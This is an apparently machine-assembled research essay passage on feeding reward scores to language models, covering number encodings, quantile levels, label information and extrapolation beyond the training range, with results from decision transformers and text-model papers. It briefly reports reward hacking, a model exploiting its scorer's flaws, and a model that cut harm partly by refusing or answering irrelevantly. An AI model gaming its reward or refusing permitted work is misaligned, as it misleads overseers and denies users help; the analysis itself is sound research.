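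The vectors for written numbers also come from a lookup table, already learned in pretraining, and close numbers need not have close vectors. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found that a small set of periodic patterns accounts for much of the structure in GPT-2 XL's embeddings of 521 numbers. A pattern that repeats every 10 numbers has the same value at 75, 85 and 95, and one that repeats every 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. On both patterns, 95 matches 85 but differs from 94.

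This structure is useful for arithmetic. Models trained from scratch were less accurate at addition, and adding just the pretrained number embeddings fixed the problem. For a reward, though, the order of the numbers matters much more than their last digits.

Numerical structure in a model's embeddings doesn't show that the model can use it to follow a request for a reward of 0.9. *Convergent Evolution* found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of several kinds of network, but also in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. It also proves that numbers with the same last digit can differ so much in other ways that a linear classifier identifies that digit little better than chance. Later layers can still combine several tokens into an overall size, and the experiments with scores in prompts show that language models do respond to them.

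### A line with corners

Gorishniy and colleagues propose an input between the table and the line, called piecewise linear encoding. It cuts the range of values into T bins and gives each bin a number c. This number is 0 if the value lies below the bin and 1 if it lies above. If the value falls inside the bin, c is the fraction of the bin below it. With four equal bins between 0 and 1, a reward of 0.6 fills the first two bins and 40% of the third, which gives (1, 1, 0.4, 0). The embedding is then

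e(r) = v₀ + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_T v_T

where v₀ to v_T are learned vectors.

At the edges of the bins, the embedding equals v₀, v₀ + v₁, v₀ + v₁ + v₂ and so on. Training can place these points anywhere, just as it can place the embeddings of control tokens. Between edges, the embedding moves in a straight line from one point to the next. With enough bins, rewards in the middle of the scale can therefore get a component that neither end has. Neighbouring rewards still share most of what the model learns.

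With a single bin, the formula reduces to the plain line used in the chess model Allie. Zhang and colleagues note that a rating of 2,500 is higher than 99.6% of players' ratings on the chess site Lichess, so almost no games come from near the top of Allie's scale. The "strong" vector is therefore trained mostly on weaker players' games, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that strength changes play in one consistent direction.

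To place the bins, Gorishniy and colleagues either put an equal share of the data in each one or let a decision tree choose edges that help predict the answer. Multiplying all values and edges by 100 changes none of the fractions, so the encoding does not depend on the scale of the reward. A plain network did depend on scale. On one dataset, its prediction error was 13.1 with raw numbers, 5.9 after standard rescaling and 5.7 after a quantile transform.

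One study compared several inputs for a transformer on eleven datasets. The table shows three datasets on which new inputs helped. The models in the last three rows have another linear layer and ReLU after the encoding.

| Input for each number | California house prices, error | Adult census data, accuracy | Gesture data, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear function | 0.465 | 85.8% | 63.2% |
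| Piecewise linear, equal shares | 0.448 | 86.7% | 65.9% |
| Piecewise linear, decision tree | 0.442 | 87.0% | 66.5% |
| Periodic | 0.464 | 87.0% | 64.6% |

On several other datasets the differences were negligible, and on one all three alternatives did worse than the plain linear function. The benefits are therefore real but modest, and they were measured on models that predict an answer from a row of data. Gorishniy and colleagues did not test a language model conditioned on one reward, whose input is a single number and a lot of text.

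### Sines, cosines and scaled tokens

The periodic input in the last row of that table replaces the reward with a set of waves:

Periodic(r) = [sin(2πc₁r), cos(2πc₁r), …, sin(2πc_k r), cos(2πc_k r)]

Training adjusts the frequencies c₁ to c_k. Low-frequency terms change slowly with the reward and give its rough size, while high-frequency terms separate rewards that are close together. Across all eleven datasets, transformers with periodic inputs had an average rank of 3.9 among 17 models, compared with 5.9 for those with linear inputs. Gorishniy and colleagues found that the initial spread of the frequencies mattered and needed tuning.

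Periodic inputs also avoid the problem with large rewards. Since sin² + cos² = 1, the vector of waves has the same length for every reward, so no value can dominate the others. But waves repeat. At a frequency of 1, rewards of 0.2 and 1.2 give the same sine and cosine, so the model needs other frequencies to tell them apart. A reward above the training range also produces a new combination of wave values instead of moving the vector further in a familiar direction.

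*xVal* (2023) introduced a simpler encoding for numbers in scientific text. It uses one learned token for all numbers and multiplies the token's vector u by the value, so a reward r becomes r u. The encoding makes the model's output a continuous function of the numbers in the text, and the paper reports that it interpolates better than digit-based encodings. To output a number, the model predicts the number token, and a separate output layer supplies the value.

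The normalisation formula weakens xVal for encoding rewards. A vector r u has the same direction for every positive r, so normalisation removes everything but the sign unless another vector at the same position, such as GPT-2's position vector, preserves information about size. *xVal* handles wide ranges by spreading a number over several learned vectors.

*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares xVal with FoNE, which encodes a number as sines and cosines and adds them to a learned number token. FoNE's frequencies follow the decimal system, so separate waves capture separate digits. According to the paper, this keeps the size of the vector constant, unlike xVal, and makes addition a simple operation on the vectors. The paper still finds that neither method meets its criteria for numerical calculation. Reward conditioning is less demanding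 because the model only has to follow a score, not multiply it.

An encoder described in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) combines waves with a direct measure of size:

num(r) = W φ(r) + MLP(log₁₀(|r| + 1)) + e(sign of r)

Here φ(r) contains sines and cosines with periods from a thousandth to a trillion, W is a learned matrix, and MLP is a small neural network. For the rewards 1, 2, 10 and 100, the logarithm gives 0.30, 0.48, 1.04 and 2.00, so the large ones remain distinguishable. The paper either uses this vector in place of a special number token or keeps the ordinary digits and adds the vector to their embeddings. For a reward, the second version would combine what the model learned from text with a direct numerical signal.

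Engineers already use such encoders for other inputs. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) turns product prices into sines and cosines, projects them to the width of a language model and compresses them into a few vectors that take the place of tokens. Emmi AI's software module *emmi.modules.layers.scalar_conditioner* encodes inputs such as angles with sines and cosines followed by a small network. A developer who wants a better reward input than w r + b can therefore use an existing encoder, but a comparison of these encoders on rewards for text is still missing.

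### Changing the weights instead of the input

A number can also control a model without becoming an input at all. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, let users choose how much each of several rewards should count, and used those numbers to mix the network's own weights. The developer keeps one copy of some of the weights for each reward. If a user gives accuracy a share of 0.7 and detail a share of 0.3, the program computes

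θ = 0.7 θ₁ + 0.3 θ₂

and then generates text with the mixed weights θ. It does this once, so generation takes no longer than usual. A further mix with the original model's weights sets the strength of the KL penalty.

The model learns to work at every setting. In each training round the program:

1. draws a prompt and a random set of shares;
2. mixes the weights and generates a reply;
3. calculates the weighted reward, minus the KL penalty;
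4. updates all the copies by reinforcement learning.

Rewarded Soups, by contrast, mixes the weights only after training.

Wang and colleagues tested three versions on news summaries, using a model with 220 million parameters. One version copied all the weights, another copied only the attention layers, and the third copied only the final layer. The rewards measured factual consistency, overlap with a reference summary and general quality. For comparison, they trained another model the same way but wrote the shares in its prompt.

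The prompted model mostly achieved better trade-offs than Rewarded Soups, but its results bunched together because changing each reward's share in the prompt had little effect on the summaries. The versions that mixed all the weights or only the attention weights spread their results evenly across the range, while mixing only the final layer spread them no better than prompting did. The attention version was nearly as good as the full one and needed only 20% of the extra memory. Rewarded Soups did better than all of these when a user wanted only one reward, because it had a model trained for that reward alone.

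This approach avoids the tokenizer, the position vectors and the normalisation of the input, because the number acts directly on the network's weights. However, a user who sets accuracy to 0.7 is asking the model to maximise a mixture of rewards in which accuracy has a 0.7 share, not to reach an accuracy score of 0.7. A developer could try mixing "weak" and "strong" weights according to a target reward, as Allie does with vectors, but Wang and colleagues did not test this, and each copy of the weights takes far more memory than a control token or a pair of vectors.

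## What is lost and gained by cutting the reward into levels

Cutting a reward into levels discards information, which was one of Chua's reasons for preferring a scalar, but simple calculations bound the loss. Part of the discarded detail is noise in the scores, so a handful of levels can keep most of the information a score carries about quality.

### How much information a label carries

The unit of information is the bit. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. If a share p of the texts gets each label, the average information in a label is

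H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the labels. When a fixed rule assigns the labels, H is also the amount by which seeing the label lowers an ideal model's average loss on a text, provided that nothing else in the context hints at the label. The table spreads this gain over a sentence of 20 tokens.

| Labels | Bits per sentence | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" for 5% of sentences, "bad" for 95% | 0.29 | 0.014 |
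| Two equal levels | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Four equal levels | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| Five equal levels | 2.32 | 0.12 |

The 5% split is realistic. Korbak has said that the team tended to set cautious thresholds, giving the "good" token to only about the safest 5% of sentences.

In the toxicity experiment by Lu and colleagues, GPT-2 large's text had a perplexity of 11.31, or 3.5 bits per token. The 0.014 bits per token that a model gains by using the label is only about 0.4% of that. Early in training, a model can lower its loss far more by learning grammar and common phrases than by using the label, and a short finetuning run may end before it has learned much from the label.

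The surrounding text also makes the label less useful. If the previous three sentences are insults, the model can already predict that the next one will probably be "bad". Once a sentence contains an insult, the label does little to help the model predict the remaining words.

But this average combines two very different gains. The "good" token makes each good sentence 20 times more probable, a gain of 4.3 bits, while the "bad" token gives a gain of only 0.07 bits. The more informative token is also rare. At 20 tokens per sentence, the 3.32 billion training tokens that Korbak and colleagues used would contain about 8 million good sentences, and the large drop in toxicity shows that their model did learn from the control token. But a finetuning set of 100,000 replies would have only 5,000 good ones.

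Developers can strengthen a weak label by changing how often each level appears in training. Lu and colleagues pick a level at random, each equally likely, and then pick a text from that level. Doing this with "good" and "bad" would raise the label's information to one bit per sentence, but the model would see each good sentence much more often and might memorise it.

### When finer scores only add noise

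An exact score can carry many more bits than a control token. If scores with three decimal places are spread evenly from 0 to 1, each carries about 10 bits. Some of those bits may reflect features of the text other than its quality. For example, a reward model might give 0.813 to one reply and 0.809 to another because the first is slightly longer.

In the example of the four replies, C scored 0.80 and D scored 0.95. Suppose each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.15, and nothing else is known about the replies. D then has a 76% chance of being the better reply. If the scores were 0.80 and 0.81, the higher-scoring reply would have only a 52% chance of being better.

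The same reasoning shows how many levels are worth having. If true quality follows a bell curve and the reward model adds independent errors with half the standard deviation of quality, the model ranks two random texts correctly about 85% of the time. The table shows how much information each label gives about true quality under these assumptions.

| Equal-sized levels | Information in the label | Information about true quality | Examples per level, out of 100,000 |
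|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 bit | 0.54 bits | 50,000 |
| 5 | 2.32 bits | 0.94 bits | 20,000 |
| 10 | 3.32 bits | 1.07 bits | 10,000 |
| Exact score | no fixed limit | 1.16 bits | no levels |

Two levels lose more than half of the useful information, so Chua's objection is a strong one against a single "good" token. Five levels keep 81% of the information and ten keep 92%. Going from five levels to ten adds 0.13 bits but halves the number of training examples for each token. A more accurate scorer would justify more levels. If the spread of its errors were a tenth of the spread in quality, the exact score would carry 3.3 bits, and five levels could keep at most 2.3.

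Reinforcement learning provides some indirect evidence, because developers there also choose between exact and coarse rewards, although the reward only guides training and is never an input to the model. *Echo-N1* (2025) trains a model for empathetic conversation, using reward models that estimate the probability that a reply is better than a reference reply. With a scalar reward model, turning this probability into a discrete reward gave better results and delayed reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the scorer's flaws. The paper suggests that a coarse reward is harder to exploit and closer to human judgment, since people find it more natural to compare two answers than to estimate probabilities.

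*SWE-RL* (2025) found the opposite for software repair. Its continuous reward measured how similar the model's code change was to the correct one, from 0 to 1. The discrete alternative gave 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The continuous reward produced better repairs, while the average discrete reward was still close to zero at the end of training.

The two results are compatible. Exact matches were so rare that the discrete reward was almost always 0, so it carried almost no information. The similarity score also comes from a fixed comparison with a known answer, so small differences in it contain no noise from human judgement, though they don't necessarily mean that the code works better. A coarse reward should work best when the scorer is noisy and many texts fall on each side of the cut.

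### Equal widths and equal counts

A developer who has chosen to use five levels must also decide where to put the boundaries between them. Equal-width levels each cover an equal share of the score range, while equal-count levels, or quantiles, each contain the same number of texts. The choice matters most when scores bunch together, as toxicity scores do.

Suppose the share of texts with a toxicity of t or less is t to the power 0.25. Most texts then score near zero, and the rest are spread thinly up to 1.

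| Level | Equal-width range | Share of texts | Equal-count range | Share of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 0–0.2 | 67% | 0–0.0016 | 20% |
| Second | 0.2–0.4 | 13% | 0.0016–0.026 | 20% |
| Third | 0.4–0.6 | 8% | 0.026–0.13 | 20% |
| Fourth | 0.6–0.8 | 7% | 0.13–0.41 | 20% |
| Most toxic | 0.8–1 | 5% | 0.41–1 | 20% |

Equal-width levels carry 1.55 bits here, compared with 2.32 for equal-count levels. The best equal-width level contains two thirds of all texts and has an average toxicity of 0.04, while the best equal-count level averages 0.0003. A user who requests the best level would get much cleaner text from an ideal model trained with equal-count levels, if the scorer can distinguish between texts with such low toxicity. If it can't, two or three of the five equal-count levels differ only by noise.

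Equal-sized quantiles work poorly when the texts worth requesting are rare. If only 1% of essays score above 0.9, most essays in the top fifth don't reach that score. Ten equal-width levels would give the excellent essays their own token, but that token would have only 1,000 examples in a dataset of 100,000. A developer could instead use uneven quantiles, such as the top 1%, the next 9% and then larger groups, to make the levels narrowest among the high-scoring texts that users want.

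### When the scorer or the data changes

Perspective, the Google service that Lu and colleagues used to score toxicity, changes over time. They measured an average highest toxicity of 0.196 for their model in 2022. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* scored the same model with the 2023 version and got 0.148. The paper then reports that its own model is 62% less toxic than one trained with PPO, but it compares a 2023 score of 0.082 with a PPO score of 0.218 from 2022, so some of that gap comes from the change in Perspective.

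A language model conditioned on raw scores has the same problem. If a developer adds training data scored by a newer reward model, a label of 0.8 may mean different things in the old and new data. Rescaling each set of scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 corrects for a scorer that adds a constant or stretches the scale, but not for one that changes the relative sizes of the gaps between scores.

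Replies A to D scored 0.10, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95. If a new scorer outputs log-odds instead, the scores become −2.2, 0, 1.4 and 2.9. The gap between C and D was half the gap between B and C on the old scale, but is slightly the larger of the two on the new one. Standard rescaling does not undo this change. Quantile labels depend only on rank, so they stay the same as long as both scorers put the replies in the same order.

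Ranks protect against changes in scale, but a text's rank depends on the other texts in the pool. As Lu and colleagues added samples from the improving model to their pool, toxicity fell in every quantile, so the token for the worst fifth stood for less toxic text at the end of training than at the start. A developer who needs a fixed standard, such as "no personal information", should cut at a fixed score instead of by rank.

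### Good replies and easy prompts

Some prompts lead to higher scores than others, whatever the quality of the replies. Suppose three replies to an easy question score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and three replies to a hard one score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A single threshold of 0.6 labels every reply to the easy question "good" and every reply to the hard question "bad".

The model sees the prompt, which in this example already determines the label. The label therefore adds no information about the reply, and an ideal model would ignore it, even though the labels are evenly split and so seem to carry one bit each. Adding levels wouldn't help much. With three equal levels over the pool, the hard question's replies would never get the top label, and the easy question's would never get the bottom one.

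Ranking the replies within each prompt solves this problem. The best reply to the hard question gets the top label despite its score of 0.5, and the worst reply to the easy one gets the bottom label despite its score of 0.7. The labels then distinguish better from worse replies to the same prompt.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* applied Lu and colleagues' method to summaries of Reddit posts, but sorted the samples separately for each post instead of in one pool. It sampled 96 summaries of each post, divided them into fifths by reward and trained on two from each fifth. The paper calls this change "crucial for training" but gives no scores for the pooled version. The resulting model reached an average reward of 3.52 with about a sixth as many training prompts as PPO, which reached 3.38.

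Ranking within prompts requires several replies to each prompt, so it suits finetuning better than pretraining on ordinary documents. It also removes any absolute standard, so if all 96 replies to a dangerous request are harmful, the least harmful still gets the top label. A developer can also make scalar rewards relative to each prompt by subtracting the prompt's average score. This adjusts for the prompt's difficulty and keeps the size of the gaps between replies, including gaps that are only noise.

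### What happens with more levels

When Lu and colleagues raised the number of quantiles from three to nine, toxicity fell and the language got slightly worse. They explain that a finer division raises the average reward in the best quantile, so the top token stands for better text and the model moves further from the original.

This explanation also shows why the test can't measure how much resolution helps. With three quantiles, the top token stands for the best third of the pool, and with nine, the best ninth. If rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average in the top group rises from 0.83 to 0.94. Raising the threshold of a single "good" token would have a similar effect. To isolate resolution, a test would keep the top group at one ninth of the pool and vary only the number of levels below it.

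With enough data, a model can use many more levels. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one transformer to play 41 Atari games from recordings of other agents. They cut the return-to-go into levels one point wide, from −20 to 100, instead of using a linear layer as Chen and colleagues did. All the games share the resulting set of about 120 return tokens.

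They could use one scale because they had also reduced each reward to −1, 0 or +1, however many points the game awarded. The model therefore can't distinguish a large bonus from a small one. But a positive reward lowers the return by exactly one level, and the next return token shows the change, whereas the vector in Chen and colleagues' Qbert code is nearly constant.

Tokens also let the model predict a probability for every possible return. Lee and colleagues chose tokens because a program can sample a high but plausible return from these probabilities, so no person has to set a target.

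Lee and colleagues' largest model, with 200 million parameters, reached 126% of human performance, averaged over the middle half of the game scores. It beat the same kind of model without return tokens in 31 of the 41 games. The recordings contained 4.1 billion steps, an average of about 34 million for each return level, so most levels probably had plenty of examples. The team also kept poor play in the data, partly because they described expertise as a matter of degree and doubted that one yes-or-no rule could define it.

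These results show that a transformer can use over a hundred ordered tokens even though their order isn't built into the model. They come from a single training run, with no comparison to fewer levels or a continuous return, so they don't establish whether the model needs that many tokens.

### Direct comparisons

Published comparisons of continuous and discrete reward inputs in the same language model, trained on the same data, are hard to find. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* comes close, but it compares ways of writing the levels, not numbers of levels. For toxicity, replacing the five quantile tokens with five phrases, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic", lowered the average maximum toxicity from 0.148 to 0.082 at almost the same perplexity. For summaries, using words from "Horrible" to "Excellent" instead of quantile tokens raised the average reward from 3.52 to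 3.58. GPT-4 preferred these summaries to PPO's half the time, compared with 36% for the model with quantile tokens.

The words and the new tokens both divided the data into fifths, so the words did not divide it more finely. The words probably helped because the model already associated them with suitable text, whereas it had to learn the new tokens from scratch.

In the paper's dialogue test, GPT-3.5 sorted replies into four categories. One model received the category as a phrase, such as "Harmless and very helpful", and a model based on SteerLM received it as digits, such as "harmful:0,helpful:2". The phrases increased the number of replies in the best category by 49% and halved the number of harmful replies. The model given digits became less harmful, partly by refusing to answer or giving irrelevant replies, but it did not become more helpful. This is evidence against using digits as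 labels in that set-up, but not against continuous rewards, because the digits also stood for coarse categories.

Restricting the scorer to a few categories can also make its judgements more reliable. When GPT-3.5 wrote free-form comments on summaries, it sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary, and training on those comments brought no improvement. It was more consistent when it had to choose from a fixed list.

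The most direct comparison comes from music. Sulun et al. (2022), in *Symbolic music generation conditioned on continuous-valued emotions*, trained transformers to write pieces for several instruments. They labelled each piece with two continuous numbers, for how pleasant and how energetic its emotion is. This worked better than control tokens, judged by how well the models predicted notes and how closely the emotion of the generated music matched the requested numbers. The second measure favours a model that receives exact numbers. Emotion also differs from a reward because it has no "best" value to request.

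### An experiment that would decide the matter

A fair test would start from one pretrained model and one set of prompts, with many scored replies to each prompt. To remove differences in scale and difficulty, every label would come from the reply's rank within its prompt, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Only the input would vary:

| Input | Value the model receives |
|---|---|
| Five tokens | which fifth the reply falls in |
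| Fifty tokens | which fiftieth the reply falls in |
| Linear function, rounded | the midpoint of the reply's fifth |
| Linear function, exact | the exact rank |
| Piecewise linear function, exact | the exact rank |

The five tokens and the rounded linear function carry the same information, so any difference between them would come from the form of the input. Comparing the rounded and exact linear versions, which have the same form, would show the effect of resolution. Testing the piecewise version would show whether using a single straight line had limited how well the model could use the exact number.

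The requests also have to match. Asking one model for the top fifth and another for a rank of 1 would repeat the problem with Lu and colleagues' test. For the models with exact ranks, the program could draw a new target between 0.8 and 1 for each reply, which in an ideal model selects the same text as the top-fifth token. A second comparison could use the top token of the fifty and targets between 0.98 and 1. Neither model with five levels can be given that narrower request, so any practical benefit of finer resolution should appear in this second comparison.

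People, or a reward model not used in training, would judge the replies, and the researchers would record how far each model had moved from the original. They would repeat the test with 10,000 and 1,000,000 replies and with extra noise added to the scores. If conditioning on the exact number works better only on the small dataset, its advantage comes from the model sharing what it learns across scores. If the narrower request raises the training reward but people see no improvement, the extra resolution has only taught the model the scorer's errors. GPT-2 small would be enough for a first attempt, since Korbak and colleagues found large effects from control tokens at that size.

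## Asking for a higher reward than the training data contains

Chua preferred a scalar partly because a user could request a reward of 2 from a model whose training texts scored at most 1. The model will produce text for such a request, but the training data don't determine what that text should be. In the clearest experiments with agents, the achieved reward levels off once the requested reward is high enough. Developers can raise the reward without extrapolating, either by scoring new samples and training on them or by choosing a high target that the data still support.

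### Why the request has no defined answer

If no text scored r, conditioning on r means dividing zero by zero, as with the target of 0.9 in the example of the four replies. For a continuous reward, the formula uses densities, because any exact value has probability zero. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the policy for a target return R as

new probability of an action = usual probability × f(R | state, action) / f(R | state)

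where f is the density of returns in the recorded behaviour. If the recorded behaviour never earns returns around R, the denominator is zero and the formula has no value.

A network given a reward above the training range still produces an output, because it computes a function of whatever number it receives. Suppose training rewards run from 0 to 1 and one network adds the requested reward, r, to the score of every polite word, while another adds r or 1, whichever is smaller. The two networks behave identically on all the training data, so their training loss is the same. At a target of 2, the first adds twice as much as it did at 1, and the second adds the same amount as before. A third network could fit the same data and write nonsense at 2. Which one a developer gets depends on the architecture and the training run. Layer normalisation, for example, flattens large inputs and so makes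 levelling off more likely.

The highest score in a dataset may be lower than the highest score possible. If the best of 100,000 replies scored 0.97, better replies probably exist, so a model asked for 0.98 could be right to produce a reply unlike any in the data. But if the scorer never gives more than 1, no reply can satisfy a request for 2.

The range of rewards in the data also varies by prompt. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard question, a target of 0.9 is within the dataset's overall range, but no reply to the hard question scored above 0.5. A user can therefore ask a model to extrapolate without choosing a target outside the overall range.

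### Requested and achieved returns

Chen and colleagues gave the decision transformer a wide range of target returns. The achieved return rose with the target, and it matched the target almost perfectly in Pong and on two of the simulated robots. This shows that the target controls behaviour, but matching a target below the best return in the dataset isn't evidence of extrapolation. They conclude that the model can sometimes extrapolate, citing Seaquest, where they could request returns above the dataset's maximum.

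The settings and scores for the main Atari experiment make this conclusion doubtful. The table compares each target with the best episode in the dataset and gives average scores in game points for the decision transformer and for the same network without a return input.

| Game | Target | Target relative to best episode | Implied best episode | Score with return input | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
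| Breakout | 90 | about 1× | 90 | 77 | 41 |
| Pong | 20 | about 1× | 20 | 17 | 10 |
| Qbert | 2,500 | about 5× | 500 | 2,216 | 2,464 |
| Seaquest | 1,450 | about 5× | 290 | 1,129 | 969 |

Without a return input, the network only imitates the recordings, yet it scored about five times as high as the implied best episode in Qbert and three times as high in Seaquest. Imitation is unlikely to produce such scores, so the recorded returns and the game scores are probably on different scales. This would happen if the recordings counted every positive reward as 1, as Lee and colleagues did for their 41 games. The best recorded Seaquest episode may then have earned far more game points than the decision transformer did. In Breakout and Pong, the targets were close to the dataset's maximum and the agent fell short of them, so these games don't show extrapolation either.

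The released code sets a target of 14,000 for Qbert instead of 2,500, but this did not significantly change performance. Very high targets can also hurt performance. For HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, the decision transformer did better with a target of half the expert's return because the dataset contained relatively low returns.

In *Online Decision Transformer*, Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022) trained a model on recordings of a mediocre agent controlling the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and then varied the target return. The achieved return rose with the target up to about 0.85 on their scale and then levelled off. It stayed near the model's best performance even at targets far outside the data.

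Experiments with text models show parts of a similar curve. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues' experiment, win rates rose with the requested score, but the highest request was the top of the training scale, so the model was not extrapolating. Hu and colleagues came closer to extrapolation by requesting 5.0, well above most of their training scores, but their preference for one high target doesn't show whether quality kept rising or had already levelled off.

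A reward above the training range can also have a different effect when it is written in digits than when it is embedded as a number. The phrase "12 out of 10" appears many times in a language model's pretraining text, mostly in enthusiastic reviews, so the model has a learned response to a request for 12, which may be to produce more enthusiastic text instead of better text.

Developers could test extrapolation in text by training a model only on replies that scored below 0.8, requesting scores from 0.5 to 0.95, and scoring the results with the same reward model. They would know that scores above 0.8 are achievable because the replies they withheld scored that high. The test would compare a model that receives the requested score as an embedded number with one that receives it as written digits and one that always receives its highest reward token.

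### What return-conditioned learning needs

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when a model trained on unlimited data earns the return a user requests. They proved that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step,

requested return − average achieved return ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

H is the number of steps, and ε is the largest chance that an action has an unexpected result. The return coverage, α, is the chance that the recorded behaviour earns exactly the requested return, and it must be above zero for every starting state. The target must also drop by the amount of each reward the agent collects.

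Text generation meets two of these conditions. Adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text, and a fixed reward model always gives that text the same score, so ε is zero. The reward comes only at the end, so a constant target is correct. With ε at zero, the right-hand side is zero for any positive α. An ideal language model therefore achieves any score that the training distribution can produce for that prompt, however rarely. If the requested score is higher than the training distribution can produce, α is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

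When scores are noisy, asking for a higher reward can produce a lower one. In one published example, a safe action always earns 0.9, while a gamble earns 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The training data contains both equally often. If a user requests a return of 1, the model always gambles, because only gambles ever earned 1, and it averages 0.1. Ratings from single human readers could cause the same problem in text, since a divisive reply may get top marks from a few readers when a solid one never does. The risk is greatest for the highest targets, because the examples that reached them are the most likely to have been lucky.

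Limited data make rare scores harder to request even without noise. In the bound for finite data, the effect of training error is proportional to 1/α, so the same error can matter ten times as much for a score that is ten times rarer. The bound also shrinks only with the fourth root of the dataset's size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues don't know whether this rate is the best possible. They note that a simple, well-structured model can learn about high returns from low-return examples. This supports using a scalar input, because a single function then learns from every score.

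They tested this on a point moving around a plane. The recordings were random walks that drifted towards the top right, and the goal was in the centre. In one version, the reward was 1 per step at the goal but −1 per step in a ring around it, so few if any recorded walks had a positive total. Models conditioned on return, including the decision transformer, never learned to achieve a positive return. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, they did well, because even poor walks showed which direction was better. A language model is probably more likely to exceed its data when small improvements to a text steadily raise its score than when only a rare kind of text scores much higher.

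In *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024) extended the analysis to targets at or above the dataset's maximum. Under their assumptions, 1/α grows at least as fast as the square of the target when returns are discrete, and at least as fast as the target to the power of 1.5 when they are continuous. They conclude that the achieved return must fall as the target rises, but this doesn't follow from the inequality alone, because the gap doesn't have to grow when its upper limit does. In Zheng and colleagues' hopper results, for example, the achieved return stayed level.

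### Scoring new samples and training again

Developers can sample from the model, score the samples and train on the results, which avoids guessing what higher-scoring text looks like. Lu and colleagues did this with the top reward token, as described earlier. If the rewards in their pool were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the top fifth would start at 0.8 and average 0.9. If they then doubled the pool with samples whose rewards were spread like those of that top fifth, the new top fifth would start at about 0.93 and average about 0.97. The top token would then stand for better text, even though nobody had requested a score outside the data.

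Sampling also produces texts that were not in the original data. If one of them scores higher than anything before it, it enters the pool with its measured score. The method can therefore exceed the previous maximum, but only if the model samples a higher-scoring text, so high-scoring texts that the model almost never writes don't help.

In Lu and colleagues' sentiment experiments, GPT-2 large never wrote a positive continuation in 25 attempts at each of 2,500 negative test prompts, but the trained model did so almost half the time. The scorer had given high scores to continuations of other prompts, so the model applied what it had learned from those prompts to the negative ones, without having to go beyond the top of the reward scale.

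Zheng and colleagues' online decision transformer applies the same idea to a numerical return. They fill a store with the best recorded episodes, then have the agent play one episode with a target of twice the expert's return. The agent usually falls short, so before training they relabel the episode with the return it actually earned. The new episode replaces the oldest one in the store, the model trains for 300 updates, and the cycle repeats. An unrealistic target does little damage because it never enters the training data. When they left out the relabelling, the hopper's performance quickly stalled at a poor level.

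After 200,000 steps of new experience, the hopper trained on mediocre recordings improved its score from 67.0 to 97.5. Across eight datasets of simulated walking and running, the gains totaled 49.7 points, compared with 5.6 for implicit Q-learning, a leading method that learns the value of actions. The hopper dataset accounts for 30.6 of the 49.7 points, and scores on several others barely changed. The two methods finished close together because implicit Q-learning started with higher scores.

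The model became much less controllable as it improved. After finetuning, the hopper earned nearly the same return for any target above about 0.1, whereas before finetuning this was true only for targets above 0.85. The new data came almost entirely from one high target, so the model had learned to behave in a single way. A developer who wants to request different scores would have to keep older, lower-scoring examples in the training data.

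Relabelling also fails if the model's attempts are uninformative. Yan and colleagues built a one-step task in which the agent picks a number from −1 to 1. The reward is 0 at −1, rises to a peak of 1 at 0, and falls to −1 at the other end. The recordings contain only choices near the two ends. A model trained on them learns to associate a return of −1 with choosing 1, and a return of 0 with choosing −1. Extrapolating linearly to a return of 1 gives a choice of −3, which is outside the range. The online decision transformer never found the best choice, which lies between the two recorded groups.

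They fixed this by adding a term from TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that estimates the value of each action and adjusts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. The estimate indicates how to change an action to raise the reward, whereas a return-conditioned model only maps a desired reward to an action. Averaged over four robots, the online decision transformer trained on random behaviour scored 18 after finetuning without the TD3 term and 66 with it.

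*Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) drops relabelling altogether. It finds that relabelling makes training unstable with GRPO, the algorithm that Luo and colleagues used as a baseline. GRPO compares how likely an action is now with how likely it was when the agent took it. If the developer changes the target in between, the two probabilities are conditioned on different targets and are no longer comparable. The paper reports better results than earlier online decision transformers, so conditional training followed by ordinary reinforcement learning may work well.

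### Choosing a high target that the data support

A developer can also choose a better target for each prompt without changing the data. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a second predictor to estimate the highest return that the data support from the current state, and use this estimate as the target. For the two questions above, the target would be about 0.5 for the hard one and 0.9 for the easy one.

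Liu and colleagues' agent updates the target at every step, which lets it combine the start of one recorded episode with the end of another. An ordinary decision transformer with a realistic, consistent target can't be relied on to do better than the best single episode. Liu and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, their method does at least as well as any such target. The gain may be smaller for text because two replies rarely share exactly the same partial text, so the model would have to recognise openings that are only similar.

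Lee and colleagues' multi-game model draws its target at random from returns that are both high and plausible. The model first predicts P(R), the probability of each return R from the current position. The program then picks a return with probability proportional to

P(R) × exp(kR)

where a larger k favours higher returns. *Large Sequence Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023), a survey, describes this as guiding the model with a classifier for expert play. The exponential acts as that classifier, since it treats a higher return as more likely to come from an expert. A return with zero probability stays at zero, so an accurate model never receives an impossible request.

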